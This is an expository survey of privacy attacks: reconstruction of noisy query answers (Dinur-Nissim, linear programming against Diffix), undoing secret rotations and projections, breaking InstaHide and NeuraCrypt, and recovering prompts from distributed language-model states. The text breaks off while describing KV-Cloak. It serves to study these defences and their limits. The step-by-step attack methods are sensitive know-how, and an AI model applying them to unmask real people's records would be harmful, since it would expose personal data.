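| Credit card applications | 690 | 15 | 97.0% |
| U.S. census extract | 199,523 | 40 | 91.6% |
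| Synthetic phone records | 2,000,000 | 6 | 91.3% |

An attacker could get some of these right by predicting the secret from the other attributes. To rule that out, the researchers replaced the secret attribute in the Adult data with coin flips, and the attack did about as well. Another version of the attack, which needs at most 32 questions per person, found 55.4% of people open to attack and was right about 91.7% of them. Even a strict cap on questions would therefore not have protected everyone.

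Aircloak responded to the researchers' first attack by saying that the conditions it needs rarely hold in real data. The later cloning attack uses a few extra questions to check whether its conditions hold for a given person.

### How much noise any system needs

The attacks on TableBuilder and Diffix exploit how each system generates its noise. Dinur and Nissim (2003), in *Revealing Information While Preserving Privacy*, had already proved limits that apply to any method of generating it.

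In Dinur and Nissim's model, each of n people has one secret bit, 1 for yes and 0 for no. The attacker can choose any subset of the people and ask how many have a 1. Every answer is within E of the truth. After asking about every subset, the attacker looks for a list of n bits whose count for each subset is within E of the answer given. At least one such list exists, because the true data qualify. They showed that any such list differs from the true data in at most 4E places. With 1,000 people and E = 25, the attacker gets at least 900 of the bits right.

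The proof starts with the people whose true bit is 1 but whose bit in the attacker's list is 0. The attacker doesn't need to know who is in this group, because the answers cover every subset, including this one. The group's true count equals its size, and its count in the list is zero. Both counts are within E of the same answer, so they differ by at most 2E, and the group contains at most 2E people. The same argument applies to people whose true bit is 0 but whose listed bit is 1, so the list is wrong for at most 4E people in total.

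An attacker can sometimes get 90% of the bits right without asking any questions. If only 50 of the 1,000 people have a 1, guessing 0 for everyone gets 95% of the bits right. With E = 25, the list of all zeros could also be consistent with every answer. The theorem therefore matters most when the secret is reasonably common or when E is small compared with the number of people who have it.

The attack also needs 2ⁿ questions, which is impossible for a dataset of 1,000 people. Dinur and Nissim's second result concerns attackers with realistic resources. *The Theory of Reconstruction Attacks* (Cohen, Nikolov and colleagues, 2020) gives a version in which the attacker asks about random subsets. The number of questions only has to be proportional to n, but the answers have to be more accurate. This attack gets at most a constant times E² bits wrong, so it recovers nearly everything when E is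 well below √n, which is 100 for 10,000 people.

The square root arises because a wrong candidate list's count on a random subset typically misses the true count by an amount proportional to the square root of the number of people it has wrong. Suppose every published answer is within E = 5 of the true count, and a candidate is wrong about 400 people. A random subset contains about half of them, and some of the errors can cancel, so the candidate's count typically differs from the true count by about √400/2 = 10. A difference of more than 10 rules the candidate out, because the two counts can't then both be within 5 of the published answer. This happens on roughly one question in three, so several thousand random questions are enough to eliminate every candidate with that many errors.

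A data holder who limits the number of questions can use less noise. *Calibrating Noise to Sensitivity in Private Data Analysis* (Dwork, McSherry and colleagues, 2016) cites earlier proofs that noise below √n can give strong protection if users ask far fewer than n questions. This fits Asghar and Kaafar's finding that noise must grow with the square root of the number of questions. Differential privacy turns that relationship into a rule for adding up privacy loss over repeated releases.

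### Reconstruction by linear programming

An attacker can't check every list of 10,000 bits to find one consistent with the answers, but can let each bit take any value between 0 and 1 and search for values that fit. An answer of 212 with E = 5 means that the values for the people in that subset must add up to between 207 and 217. Finding values that satisfy many such constraints is a linear program, a standard problem that computers solve quickly. The attacker then rounds each value to 0 or 1.

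Gaussian noise has no fixed upper limit, so the attacker may not have a reliable E. Dwork, McSherry and Talwar (2007), in *The Price of Privacy and the Limits of LP Decoding*, analysed a version that minimises the total disagreement instead:

minimise Σ_q |a_q − Σ_{i∈q} xᵢ|, with every xᵢ between 0 and 1,

where q runs over the subsets the attacker asked about, a_q is the answer for subset q, and xᵢ is the estimate for person i. This version still works when some answers are wildly wrong, as long as their share stays below about 23.9%.

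Cohen and Nissim (2018), in *Linear Program Reconstruction in Practice*, used linear program reconstruction against Aircloak's Diffix system. From December 2017 to May 2018, Aircloak offered a bounty of up to $5,000 for a successful attack. The target was a table of 827 real loans from a Czech bank. Cohen and Nissim knew the client numbers and wanted to find out which loans had a particular status.

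Their main difficulty was asking about random subsets, because listing a subset's members would take many conditions and Diffix adds noise for each one. Instead, they selected clients by doing arithmetic on the client number. For example, a question might multiply the number by a prime, raise it to the power 0.7, and count only the clients for whom a chosen decimal digit was divisible by five. By varying the prime, the power, the digit and the divisor, they produced 3,500 subsets that were random enough, each with a short description.

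The answers contained noise with a standard deviation of 4. Cohen and Nissim attacked four ranges of client numbers, containing 73, 110, 130 and 142 loans, and correctly recovered the status of every loan. In simulations with 100 people and the same noise, average accuracy passed 95% at 1,150 questions and 99% at 2,050. With 2,550 questions, accuracy fell below 95% only when the standard deviation of the noise reached 7. A laptop solved each linear program in less than four seconds.

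The attacker may not need to know who is in the database. In another simulation, Cohen and Nissim used the same approach to work out which client numbers in a range of 100 existed. They found 11 of the 12 that did, with no false positives.

Aircloak responded by restricting the functions that analysts could use. *Diffix Elm* (2022), which describes a later version, explains that attackers can no longer choose which people an answer includes. It still analyses a form of the attack for tables with randomly assigned identifiers, whose characters an attacker could use to create random subsets.

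Ordinary questions can also produce suitable subsets, so removing the arithmetic doesn't solve the problem. *The Theory of Reconstruction Attacks* gives the example of counting people with blue eyes, brown hair and a birthday in August. Enough combinations of this kind make reconstruction possible. Simpler outputs such as histograms don't expose the data in the same way, and for these a data holder can achieve differential privacy with noise well below √n.

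### Can testing replace a proof?

Francis, Diffix's main inventor and a co-founder of Aircloak, argues that researchers should take privacy methods that lack formal proofs seriously and improve them through open attacks. He compares them to the widely used cipher AES, which has no proof tying its security to a hard mathematical problem. People trust AES because it is fast and decades of attacks have failed to break it, while ciphers with such proofs are too slow for most data. He sees a similar practical problem with differential privacy. When he tried a Harvard tool on a small part of a California dataset with a strict privacy budget, three histograms and two averages used up the budget. The results were useful, but a data holder who followed the rules could never have answered another question from those data.

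Francis presents Aircloak's bounty as a model for building trust. The company published a detailed description of Diffix, let attackers use outside knowledge, and paid even for attacks that posed no serious threat. Participants could also ask to see the source code, but none did. About 30 attackers took part, and two teams succeeded. Aircloak then blocked both attacks with restrictions that he says were "not particularly onerous". He acknowledges that AES is far simpler than Diffix and that many more people have studied it.

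The comparison with AES overlooks that a cipher should give an outsider no useful information about the message, while Diffix has to give useful answers to the same people it must protect against. Diffix is therefore subject to a limit that AES doesn't face. Dinur and Nissim's theorem shows that if a system gives accurate enough answers to enough suitable questions, an attacker can reconstruct the data, no matter how many earlier attacks its designers have blocked. Gadotti and colleagues published the cloning attack in July 2018, two months after the bounty closed.

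They recommend combining several defences, such as monitoring questions, identifying users, charging for each question and simplifying the query language. They think this could be adequate in many settings without differential privacy, though it gives no formal guarantee. That may be reasonable for a hospital that gives access to a few accountable researchers, but it is much harder to justify for a public tool that anyone can query.

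Domingo-Ferrer (2025), in *How Worrying Are Privacy Attacks Against Machine Learning?*, objects instead that Dinur and Nissim's theory, which he calls very relevant, doesn't mean that every database can be uniquely reconstructed, since many databases may fit the same published answers. As in his review with Jebreel and Sánchez, he doubts that attacks on trained models work well in practice, and he concludes that burdensome defences such as differential privacy may often be unnecessary.

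He is right that the fit may not be unique, but the theorem doesn't require it to be. With 1,000 people, E = 25 and answers for every subset, a huge number of lists may fit, and each is at least 90% correct. His objection is stronger when a holder publishes only a few statistics, or very noisy ones, because very different databases may then fit and the attacker can't tell which is real.

Some successful attacks also assume an unusually well-informed attacker. Gadotti and colleagues describe an attack by Pyrgelis and colleagues on location data protected by Diffix. The attack correctly detected the presence of 50 out of 62 people, but it took about 32,000 questions per person, and the attacker already had each person's complete movements exactly as they appeared in the database.

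Published answers can expose people even when a reconstruction attack fails. *The Theory of Reconstruction Attacks* considers a data holder who picks a random half of the records, answers every question from that half alone, and scales up the counts. Nobody can reliably reconstruct more than about 75% of the secret bits, because an attacker can only guess the bits of people left out of the sample. But the answers are exact for the sampled half, so they can expose everyone in it.

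## Secret rotations and projections

A secret rotation adds no random noise, so an attacker has no noise to filter out or average away. It computes Y = MX, where M is the secret matrix, each column of X is one person's original record, and the matching column of Y is the masked record. M turned Ana's record (34, 42) into (−13.2, 52.4).

A matrix is orthogonal when MᵀM = I, which means that Mᵀ undoes M. Rotations are orthogonal, and so are reflections. For any such matrix,

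YᵀY = XᵀMᵀMX = XᵀX.

Each entry of XᵀX is the inner product of two records, found by multiplying their matching attributes and adding up the results. For Ana and Ben this is 34 × 51 + 42 × 58 = 4,170, and their masked records also give 4,170. A record's inner product with itself is its squared length, and the distance between two records follows from their lengths and inner product. A program that groups people by distance, or classifies each person by their nearest neighbours, therefore gives exactly the same result on the masked file, whereas added noise changes the distances and can change the result.

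The preserved lengths also leak information. An attacker who knows Farid's age and income can calculate that his record has length √(38² + 340²) = 342.1 and look for a masked record of that length. If there isn't one, Farid is not in the file. Even someone who knows only that Farid earns far more than everyone else in the file can pick out his masked record, because no other record is longer than 97.

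### Finding the matrix from known records

Suppose the attacker knows Ana's original record and has found her masked one by its length. Only two orthogonal matrices turn (34, 42) into (−13.2, 52.4). One is the holder's rotation. The other first flips the plane over the line through the origin and Ana's point, which leaves Ana where she is, and then rotates it. To three decimals, the candidates are

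| | First row | Second row |
|---|---|---|
| True matrix | 0.6, −0.8 | 0.8, 0.6 |
| False candidate | −0.907, 0.420 | 0.420, 0.907 |

When the attacker undoes each candidate matrix on Ben's masked record, the true one gives his real age and income, 51 and 58, and the false one gives 46 and 62. The false values are close because Ben's ratio of income to age is similar to Ana's. For Farid, the false matrix gives an impossible age of 325, so the attacker can reject it.

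A second known record also rules out the false candidate, which would turn Ben's record into (−21.9, 74.1), while the file contains (−15.8, 75.6). The second record must be linearly independent of the first. If Ben were twice as old as Ana and earned twice as much, both candidates would fit his record too. With n attributes, n linearly independent known records and their masked versions determine M, and the attacker can then unmask everybody. If the holder also shifts all the records by a secret amount, the attacker can cancel the shift by subtracting one known record from the rest, and so needs only one more known record.

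Attackers often have fewer known records than that. Liu, Giannella and Kargupta, in *An Attacker's View of Distance Preserving Maps for Privacy Preserving Data Mining*, analysed an attacker who picks at random among all the matrices that fit the known records and uses it to unmask someone else. They gave the chance of success as

(2/π) × arcsin( ε‖x‖ / 2d ) if ε‖x‖ is less than 2d, and 1 otherwise.

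Here x is the target's original record, ‖x‖ is its length, ε is the relative error that the attacker will accept, and d is the distance from x to the nearest combination of the known records. The attacker recovers that combination exactly, but knows only the length, d, of the rest of x and has to guess its direction.

With three attributes and one known record, the unknown part lies somewhere on a circle of radius d, and the formula gives the share of the circle that falls within the accepted error. For a record of length 100 and an accepted error of 10%, the attacker succeeds 16% of the time if d is 20, 63% of the time if d is 6, and always if d is 5 or less.

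Giannella, Liu and Kargupta (2009), in *Breaching Euclidean Distance-Preserving Data Perturbation Using Few Known Inputs*, corrected the earlier formula, which holds only when there are exactly two more attributes than independent known records. With one more attribute than records, as in the example with Ana, the attacker chooses between two candidates and is right half the time, or always if both are close enough. With three or more, the unknown part lies on a sphere instead of a circle, and a close guess is less likely. In the example with d = 20, one extra attribute lowers the chance of a close guess from 16% to about 6%.

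Because the masked file has the same lengths and distances as the original, the attacker can calculate these odds without seeing the original records and target the most exposed person first. The attacker also doesn't need to be told which masked record belongs to whom. Giannella and colleagues matched known records to masked ones by comparing lengths and distances, which linked every known record in a synthetic file of 100,000 people and nearly every one in a real file of 18,668 records with 16 attributes. On the real file, knowing four records was enough to estimate the most exposed record the attacker could find to within 7% with a probability above 0.8. On the synthetic file, which had 100 attributes, the chance of coming within 15% stayed near zero until the attacker knew roughly 60 records, then rose sharply to 1.

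Known records aren't hard to get, since everyone in the file knows their own and a few people can pool theirs. Liu and colleagues pointed out that the data holder could withhold any record too close to the known ones, but this works only if the holder knows which records the attacker has.

### Rotations in current systems

Developers now use secret rotations to protect text embeddings. Some companies let a language model search their documents, some of which only certain staff may read. In a recent design, each access group has its own secret transform, so a search by one group doesn't match another group's documents. In *Isolation Is Not Confidentiality*, Nouyep, Puys and Salva (2026) tested published versions of this idea with three embedding models. The transforms kept the groups' searches apart. But a user who colluded with the cloud provider to obtain a few hundred original embeddings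 paired with their masked versions could recover that group's other original embeddings. Attacks such as Vec2Text can then turn embeddings back into text.

An attacker may not need to recover embeddings exactly. In an experiment in *SHARD* (2026), 50 known pairs were too few to recover rotated embeddings perfectly, but enough to rank the right document among the top ten of 10,000 candidates 92.5% of the time.

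Sometimes the system itself supplies the known records. *Geometric Data Perturbation with Noisy-Anchor Alignment for Privacy-Preserving Collaborative Learning* (2026) describes organisations that each rotate and shift their data before sending them to an analyst. Each organisation also sends a rotated, noisy copy of a shared reference table so that the analyst can align the files. If one participant gives the analyst the original table, the analyst can compare it with the rotated copies to estimate everyone's rotation. The noise on the copies makes the estimate less exact, but the private records have no added noise.

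*Privacy from Symmetry* (2026) proposes rotating the inputs that a user sends to a language model on someone else's server. The length of a rotated embedding can still reveal which word it stands for. The server also holds a rotated copy of the model's weights. Comparing these with the public weights of the same model may be enough to estimate the rotation without any known inputs.

### Matching a sample from the same population

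An attacker who knows nobody in the file may still have data on similar people, such as a public survey. If the holder's file has covariance matrix Σ_X, the masked file has covariance matrix MΣ_XMᵀ. Both matrices have the same eigenvalues, and M maps each principal direction of the original data to the matching direction of the masked data. The attacker finds the principal directions of the survey and the masked file, sorts both lists by eigenvalue and pairs them up.

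Each direction has two possible signs, since a line can point either way. If Z holds the survey's directions as columns and W holds those of the masked file, then M is approximately WDZᵀ, where D is a diagonal matrix of 1s and −1s. Liu and colleagues tried every combination of signs and kept the one that made the rotated survey look most like the masked file. With 12 attributes there are 4,096 combinations, and the search took about 35 hours on their 2006 computer. With 40 attributes there would be about a trillion. But if the holder hasn't shifted the data, M also maps the average original record to the average masked one, so the attacker can often skip this search and find each sign separately by comparing the two averages along that direction.

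Liu and colleagues tested the attack on age, education and weekly working hours from the Adult data. They gave the attacker a separate sample 5% the size of the original file, and the recovered records closely followed the real ones. The attack fails when two eigenvalues are nearly equal, because a small sampling error can then swap their directions. It also fails when the data form a perfectly round cloud, which looks the same after any rotation.

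### Using only the independence of the attributes

Independent component analysis (ICA) needs neither known records nor a sample. In the standard example, several microphones at a party each record a different mixture of the same voices. ICA separates the voices by finding combinations of the recordings that are statistically independent. Each column of a rotated file is likewise a mixture of the original attributes.

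If two independent attributes are spread evenly over the same range, their plotted values fill a square. Rotation tilts the square, and the angle of its sides reveals the rotation. If both attributes are Gaussian with the same variance, the points form a round cloud, whose shape doesn't reveal the rotation. Independent component analysis (ICA) therefore requires that at most one attribute be Gaussian.

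In *Random Projection-Based Multiplicative Data Perturbation for Privacy Preserving Distributed Data Mining*, Liu, Kargupta and Ryan mixed four independent signals with a random square matrix. Independent component analysis (ICA) recovered the signals' shapes well, but not their order or scale. An attacker who runs ICA on a masked table therefore can't tell from ICA alone which recovered column is age or what its units are. According to Segalini and colleagues, Chen and Liu solved this problem by rescaling the columns to known minimum and maximum values and matching them to attributes with known distributions.

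The greater obstacle is that personal attributes are rarely independent. If income rises with age, ICA may recover hidden factors behind both instead of the ages and incomes themselves. Correlation therefore makes this attack harder, although noise filtering depends on it.

### Projecting onto fewer dimensions

Liu, Kargupta and Ryan proposed random projection as a stronger alternative to rotation. The holder fills a matrix M of r rows and n columns (r < n) with independent random numbers of mean zero, and scales it so that it preserves squared distances on average. A table with 40 attributes might shrink to 20 masked columns. Even an attacker who knew M would have only 20 equations for each person's 40 unknowns, and infinitely many records would satisfy them. Liu, Kargupta and Ryan also proved that when n is at least 2r − 1, no linear method can isolate any single original attribute, so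 ordinary ICA fails.

But infinitely many solutions can all be close to the true values. Knowing that a person's age and income add up to 76 leaves infinitely many possibilities, yet if the age must be between 33 and 35, the income is between 41 and 43. The result about linear methods also doesn't cover an attacker with known records. If a target's record is a weighted sum of known records, the masked target is the same weighted sum of the masked known records. If those masked records are linearly independent, the attacker can find the weights and recover the target exactly, without estimating M.

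The holder has to choose r, the number of masked columns, with both accuracy and privacy in mind. For records scaled to length 1, the error in an inner product has a variance of at most 2/r, so the typical error is up to 0.2 with 50 masked columns and up to 0.1 with 200. The Johnson–Lindenstrauss lemma gives a number of columns that is enough to keep every squared distance in a file within a given margin. For 10,000 records and a margin of 20%, one version gives 2,126 columns, far more than most tables of personal data have. A holder whose table has few attributes can reduce the number of columns only by accepting larger errors or doing without the lemma's assurance about distances.

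More columns also help the attacker. The survey by Liu and colleagues describes an attack that uses known pairs to estimate which original record most likely produced a masked one. In experiments, the attack became more accurate as either r or the number of known pairs grew.

In random projection, the data holder draws one matrix M and applies it to every record, so the masked file's covariance is MΣ_XMᵀ. If the original data vary mostly in one direction, the masked data usually do too. The 2006 paper on distance-preserving maps suggested random projection as a remedy for eigenvector matching because the masked data would have equal variance in every direction, but that is true only on average over all the matrices the holder might draw.

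### The Decoy study

In 2026, Segalini and colleagues exploited such directions in the study that introduced the masking scheme Decoy. They considered a data owner who hires a provider to train a forecasting model. The provider sees ordinary inputs, such as the weather, and masked versions of the confidential values to be predicted, such as a building's electricity use. The model predicts masked values, which the owner unmasks. The provider knows the type of masking and the range of the confidential values, but has none of the original values.

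In their experiments, each confidential target was a run of 32 consecutive values. The range-only PCA attack estimates the average level of each run. The provider finds the direction in which the masked runs vary most, scores each run by its position along that direction, and matches the lowest score to the bottom of the known range and the highest to the top. If electricity use lies between 200 and 600 units and a run scores three quarters of the way up, the estimate is 500 for all 32 values. The direction may point the wrong way, so the estimate could also be 300. The researchers tried both orientations for the whole file and reported the more accurate one, which favours the attacker.

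The predictor-denoising attack applies to added noise. A model that minimises squared error learns the average masked value for each set of inputs. The noise has mean zero whatever the inputs, so this is also the average original value. The provider can therefore use the predictions of the model it was hired to train as estimates of the confidential data. It can also use the noisy values directly or clip them to the known range.

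The tests used four public datasets: FaceDetection and FingerMovements (brain recordings), Heartbeat (heart sounds), and PEMS-SF (road traffic measurements). In each dataset, the first channel was the confidential target and the other channels were the shared inputs. The score was the squared error of the best attack divided by the squared error of always guessing the midpoint of the range, so a score of 1 means that no attack did better than that guess.

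| Masking method | Average normalised error |
|---|---|
| Gaussian noise | 0.05 |
| Geometric perturbation (rotation, shift and noise) | 0.61 |
| Random projection | about 0.67 |
| SiloFuse (a secret neural network that compresses the data) | about 0.67 |

Noise protected the data least, with attack errors below 0.01 on some datasets. However, the researchers had chosen its strength based on forecast accuracy, which favours weak noise. Neighbouring sensors also tend to record similar signals, so the shared inputs were unusually good predictors of the target. Results also differed between datasets in ways the averages don't show. On FaceDetection, no tested attack on geometric perturbation beat the midpoint.

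### What Decoy proves

Decoy is designed to remove the patterns that these attacks use. The owner first subtracts whatever a simple model can predict from the shared inputs. The owner then reshapes what is left in two steps, making each value's distribution Gaussian and then removing the correlations. Some versions use a neural network for the reshaping. Last, the owner applies a secret rotation and divides each record by its length, so all the masked records lie on a sphere of radius 1.

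Against the standard version and one of the neural versions, no attack that used only the range beat the midpoint on any dataset. Another neural version scored 0.79 on Heartbeat. In tests that removed one stage at a time from the neural versions, removing the secret rotation had no measurable effect, because the PCA attack finds the main direction whatever the rotation. Removing the lengths had the largest effect, raising one version's score from 0.44 to 1 on PEMS-SF.

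Segalini and colleagues also proved a lower bound on the attacker's error. They assumed that the reshaped data are exactly Gaussian, with equal variance in every direction and no correlations, and that the owner can reverse the reshaping perfectly. Rotating such data does not change their distribution. Each possible rotation, together with a suitable change of lengths, therefore corresponds to a different set of original values with the same overall distribution. All these sets produce the same masked file, so the provider's estimate must be the same for all of them. For at least one set, the estimate's mean squared error is at least the variance of the original values, which is the error of always guessing their mean.

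The proof is valid even if the provider knows the distribution of the confidential values. But it requires only that the alternative sets have the right overall distribution, not that they fit the shared inputs, so a provider who knows that electricity use rises on cold days might rule some of them out. The data in the experiments were also not exactly Gaussian. Before the final stage, the lengths of the standard version's records varied by 19% to 45% of their mean, compared with 12.5% for ideal data.

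The bound also assumes that the provider has no known pairs. On FingerMovements, when the originals of two training recordings leaked, the normalised error stayed near 0.85 for Decoy but fell to 0.12 for SiloFuse. With 128 leaked recordings, the error was about 0.02 for both SiloFuse and one of the neural versions of Decoy. On Heartbeat, the average of two leaked recordings was more than a thousand times as accurate as the midpoint, so a score of 1 on that dataset shows only that the attacks did no better than a very poor guess.

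Differential privacy bounds how much the probability of any output can change when one person's record changes, which is different from limiting reconstruction error. The bound holds for any data and regardless of what the attacker knows. Decoy has no such bound. Changing one record generally changes the angles between its masked version and the other masked records, and the secret rotation doesn't hide those angles. An attacker who knew all the other records could use the angles to check a guess about the remaining one.

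Differential privacy does not guarantee a large reconstruction error either. Segalini and colleagues cite work by Wu and colleagues showing that attackers can still infer labels accurately under a form of differential privacy that protects only the labels, because the relationship between inputs and labels remains.

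## Secret encodings for machine learning

A hospital that wants outside help training a diagnostic model could encode its X-rays and send only the encoded versions. In this approach, called instance encoding, the data holder transforms each example so that an outside party can compute on it without being able to read it. An attacker who knows some of the original records can easily undo a secret rotation, so designers have tried stronger scrambling, such as blending images together or passing them through a secret neural network. Others have proposed similar encodings for the text that people send to language models.

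In *Is Private Learning Possible with Instance Encoding?*, Carlini, Deng and colleagues (2020) set two requirements for encoding training data. A model trained on the encodings should be about as accurate as one trained on the original data, and the encodings should reveal nothing else sensitive. They broke a leading encoding scheme and proved that the requirements conflict.

### Blended images

They broke InstaHide, a scheme that Yangsibo Huang and three colleagues proposed in 2020 for training image classifiers. To make one encoding, the holder takes two private images and, in the strongest version, four public ones, and blends all six using random weights that add up to 1. The holder then randomly flips or keeps the sign of each pixel value in the blend. The holder also blends the private images' labels with the same weights, so an encoding might carry the label "0.3 cat, 0.2 dog". Each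 private image goes into many encodings, with the other images, weights and signs chosen anew each time.

A colour image of 32 × 32 pixels has 3,072 values, so there are 2³⁰⁷² possible patterns of sign flips. But a flip changes only a value's sign, such as turning 0.4 into −0.4, so an attacker can remove the effect of any pattern by ignoring the signs. The attacker still has the size of each value in the blend.

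Two encodings of the same private image still resemble each other slightly. Carlini and colleagues trained a neural network on encodings they had made themselves to recognise such pairs, and it was right 91% of the time. They used it to group encodings that shared an image. Comparing an encoding with four members of a group at once raised the accuracy to 96%.

Once the attackers knew which two private images were in each encoding, they could read the weights off the blended labels. When both images had the same label, the attackers assumed the weights were equal. Each encoding gave an equation linking two unknown private images to a known blend. The public images acted as noise, which mostly averaged out because there were many equations for each private image, much as noise averages out when someone repeats a question to a noisy database.

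InstaHide's designers published a challenge of 5,000 encodings made from 100 private images, with each image appearing in about 100 of them. Carlini and colleagues reconstructed all 100 images in under an hour. Their reconstructions looked nearly identical to the originals, which were known from a separate attack on the random number generator in InstaHide's code.

Blending in more images did not stop the attack, even with more than 100 per encoding. Releasing only one encoding of each private image defeats the grouping step, but Carlini and colleagues found another method for an attacker who has the public images. In a test that blended each private image with three public ones, this method usually recovered the private image almost perfectly.

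### What a useful encoding has to reveal

The attack on InstaHide began with telling encodings apart. Carlini and colleagues proved, under stated assumptions, that an attacker can always do this to some extent if the encodings are useful. In their theorems, the attacker knows two candidate inputs with the same label and must determine which one the holder encoded. Random guessing succeeds half the time, so the attacker's advantage is the success rate minus one half.

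The most general theorem covers any method of encoding a whole dataset of n examples. The attacker tries to distinguish between two datasets that differ in one example. The theorem assumes that the encoder learns about the labelling rule only from the data, that each rule gives half of all inputs each label, and that training does slightly better than chance both for some rule and for its exact opposite. For that rule, its opposite or a second, different rule, some attacker then has an advantage of at least

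(0.99 − 2δ) / 3n,

where δ is the probability that training fails to reach the required accuracy.

Intuitively, the 3n arises because a training set for the rule can be turned into one for its opposite in at most 3n steps, each replacing one example with another that has the same label. The two sets must produce different models, so at least one step must have a detectable effect.

This rules out perfect secrecy but not strong privacy. With 1,000 examples and a negligible δ, the theorem guarantees the attacker a success rate of only about 50.03%. Differentially private methods are subject to the same limit.

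A second theorem gives the attacker a much larger advantage but needs more assumptions. It assumes that the scheme encodes inputs and labels separately, and that the attacker can run both the encoder and the training algorithm. It also assumes that models trained on the encodings can predict an input's label from its encoding with error rate ε, and that the same encoding works for many unrelated tasks.

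The attacker trains one model to predict whether a picture contains a cat, another whether it was taken outdoors, and so on. Together, the answers act as a fingerprint of the input. The bound depends on ε/γ, where γ is the share of tasks on which a random input's answers will almost always differ from any fixed list. When ε is small compared with γ, the attacker can nearly always tell which candidate the holder encoded.

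A holder might avoid this by designing an encoding for a single task. In the extreme case, the holder replaces every image with its correct label. This hides everything else about the image and allows perfect accuracy, but the holder can do it only if they already have a perfect classifier.

The third theorem makes this precise for tasks in which half the inputs have each label and the model does about equally well on both. For any τ between 0 and 1, either an efficient attacker has an average advantage of at least 1/2 − ε − τ, or the task can be learned efficiently with accuracy of at least 1 − τ. Suppose models misclassify 10% of encoded inputs (ε = 10%) and τ is 5%. If no one can efficiently build a classifier that is 95% accurate, the encoding must leak enough for the attacker to pick the right candidate about 85% of the time.

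These theorems are about telling inputs apart and do not prove that an attacker can always rebuild them. The second and third also assume that the attacker can run the holder's encoder, which a secret key would prevent.

### A secret random network

NeuraCrypt, published in 2021, was meant to let hospitals publish encoded X-rays and their diagnoses for anyone to train models on. Its secret key is a neural network with random weights, which the hospital never trains.

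The hospital cuts each X-ray into 256 patches and runs every patch through the network. Before the last layer, it adds a secret list of numbers that depends on the patch's position in the image. It then shuffles the encoded patches, using a new random order for each X-ray. Carlini, Garg and colleagues (2021) found in *NeuraCrypt is not private* that two kinds of structure survive this process. Simple statistics of an original patch, such as the average and spread of its pixel values, are related to the same statistics of its encoding. Encoded patches from the same position in different X-rays also resemble each other, because the hospital added the same position numbers to them.

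NeuraCrypt's designers had set a challenge in which the attacker must match chest X-rays to their encodings, which are given in random order. Random matching gets one pair right on average. Carlini and colleagues first used random encoders they had generated themselves to train networks to judge whether an encoded patch came from a given original patch. The networks were at most 80% accurate, compared with 50% for guessing, but combining their judgements across patches was over 95% accurate for whole images.

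Even so, the first attempt matched only about 2% of the images correctly. Each encoding has only one correct original, so even a test that was 99% accurate would wrongly accept about 100 of 10,000 candidates. But the errors were mostly unrelated to each other, so the matches still helped undo the shuffling of the patches. With the patches in order, the share of correct matches rose to about 50% and eventually to 100%. On the official challenge, the attack matched all 14,643 X-rays in under six hours on one machine.

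An attacker can also use the matches to copy the secret network. Each matched X-ray provides about half a million output values, and the network has roughly 30 million weights, so about 60 matches are enough to determine them. With the copy, the attacker can encode any X-ray and check whether it is in the hospital's file.

The designers replied that this challenge was only a simplified test, since an attacker who already has all the originals has no reason to attack. In their main challenge, the attacker has the encodings and X-rays from other sources, and nobody had solved it when the attack paper appeared. Matching known images is a lesser achievement than rebuilding unknown ones, which the attack on InstaHide did.

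Carlini and colleagues answered that a real attacker can easily get some originals, for example by having a scan at the hospital. They also pointed out that cryptographers decades ago stopped judging ciphers by their resistance to attackers with so little information. If someone later finds an attack that needs no originals, it will work on every file that hospitals have already published.

### PEOPL and uncertainty about the key

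NeuraCrypt's designers based their privacy argument on an ideal encoding, which secretly swaps each possible image for a random one with the same label. This hides everything except the label, but the encoder has to know the correct label of every possible image. Carlini and colleagues proved that any encoder has this problem if, as in the ideal, images with the same label have identically distributed encodings and each encoding, viewed as an image, still has the right label. If a learning algorithm does somewhat better than chance on the encodings, anyone who can use the encoder can extract a nearly perfect classifier with two labelled examples, so they don't need to train one.

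Several of NeuraCrypt's designers later argued in *PEOPL* (Esfahanizadeh, Yala and colleagues, 2023) that neither set of impossibility results applies to their setting. The 2020 theorems do not allow for secret keys. The 2021 theorem concerns perfect privacy and an encoder that has information about the labelling rule, whereas PEOPL draws its random network independently of the data and does not aim for perfect privacy.

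They are right about what the theorems assume. But Carlini and colleagues also noted in 2021 that the earlier distinguishing attacks work on keyed encodings if the attacker can have inputs of their choice encoded. PEOPL's attacker cannot do this and has none of the original data that was encoded in the file.

To measure privacy, Esfahanizadeh and colleagues used

H(T | encodings, labels, prior knowledge),

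the attacker's average remaining uncertainty, in bits, about the secret encoder T. They proved that applying a second, independently drawn encoder never lowers this score, which was their reason for using networks with many layers.

In tests on chest X-rays, an attacker tried to predict a sensitive attribute that the hospital had not published. On a scale where 50 is guessing and 100 is perfect ranking, the attacker scored 86 against a one-layer linear encoder but only 52 against a seven-layer network. Two hospitals could also pool their data without sharing a key, and diagnostic models trained on their separately encoded X-rays averaged 82, the same as models trained on the originals.

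The privacy score is much harder to establish than the accuracy because computing it would require the probability of every possible key. Esfahanizadeh and colleagues tested a practical attack instead. According to their analysis, an imperfect attacker's uncertainty is only an upper bound on the true score, so a better attacker may be far less uncertain.

The score also measures uncertainty about the key, which isn't always the same as uncertainty about the patients. A holder could get a high score by leaving every record readable and attaching secret random numbers to each one. Esfahanizadeh and colleagues point out this example and show that their network does not have the problem. They also write that their experiments do not guarantee privacy against all attackers and that PEOPL "should not be used in real-world sensitive settings today".

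### Shuffled language-model states

A language model splits text into tokens (words or pieces of words) and represents each token as a list of numbers that it updates layer by layer. If a user's device runs the first few layers and other people's computers run the rest, those people can see the lists. In *Prompt Inference Attack on Distributed Large Language Model Inference Frameworks*, Luo, Yu and Xiao (2025) reconstructed prompts from unprotected lists with over 90% accuracy when the attacker could query the system without limit. This worked even when the attacker's training text was about different subjects from the prompts. With few queries and no training text, accuracy was usually still above 50%.

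The attack works because each list depends mainly on its own token. When Luo and colleagues changed "dog" to "cat" in a sentence, the list at that position changed far more than the lists after it.

One possible defence is to shuffle the numbers in each list. *When Shuffling Fails* (Yi, Cheng and colleagues, 2026) reports that Thomas and colleagues showed at the 2025 machine-learning conference ICML how an attacker can get around this. The attacker has a copy of the public model, so they can compute the list that each candidate token would produce after the text recovered so far. They then sort the computed list and the shuffled list before comparing them. Shuffling changes only the order of the numbers, so the sorted lists match when the guess is right.

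KV-Cloak combines shuffling with other secret transforms. It protects the key-value cache, where a language model stores results for earlier tokens so that it does not have to recompute them. Services often move these caches between machines or share them between requests. KV-Cloak takes a block of b tokens, usually 16 in the tests, and stores

C = SP(VM + A),

where V has one row of numbers for each token, M is a secret rotation of the columns, A adds a secret marker to one row, P shuffles the rows, and S is a secret transform that mixes them. Each block gets a new P, but KV-Cloak reuses S, M and the marker.

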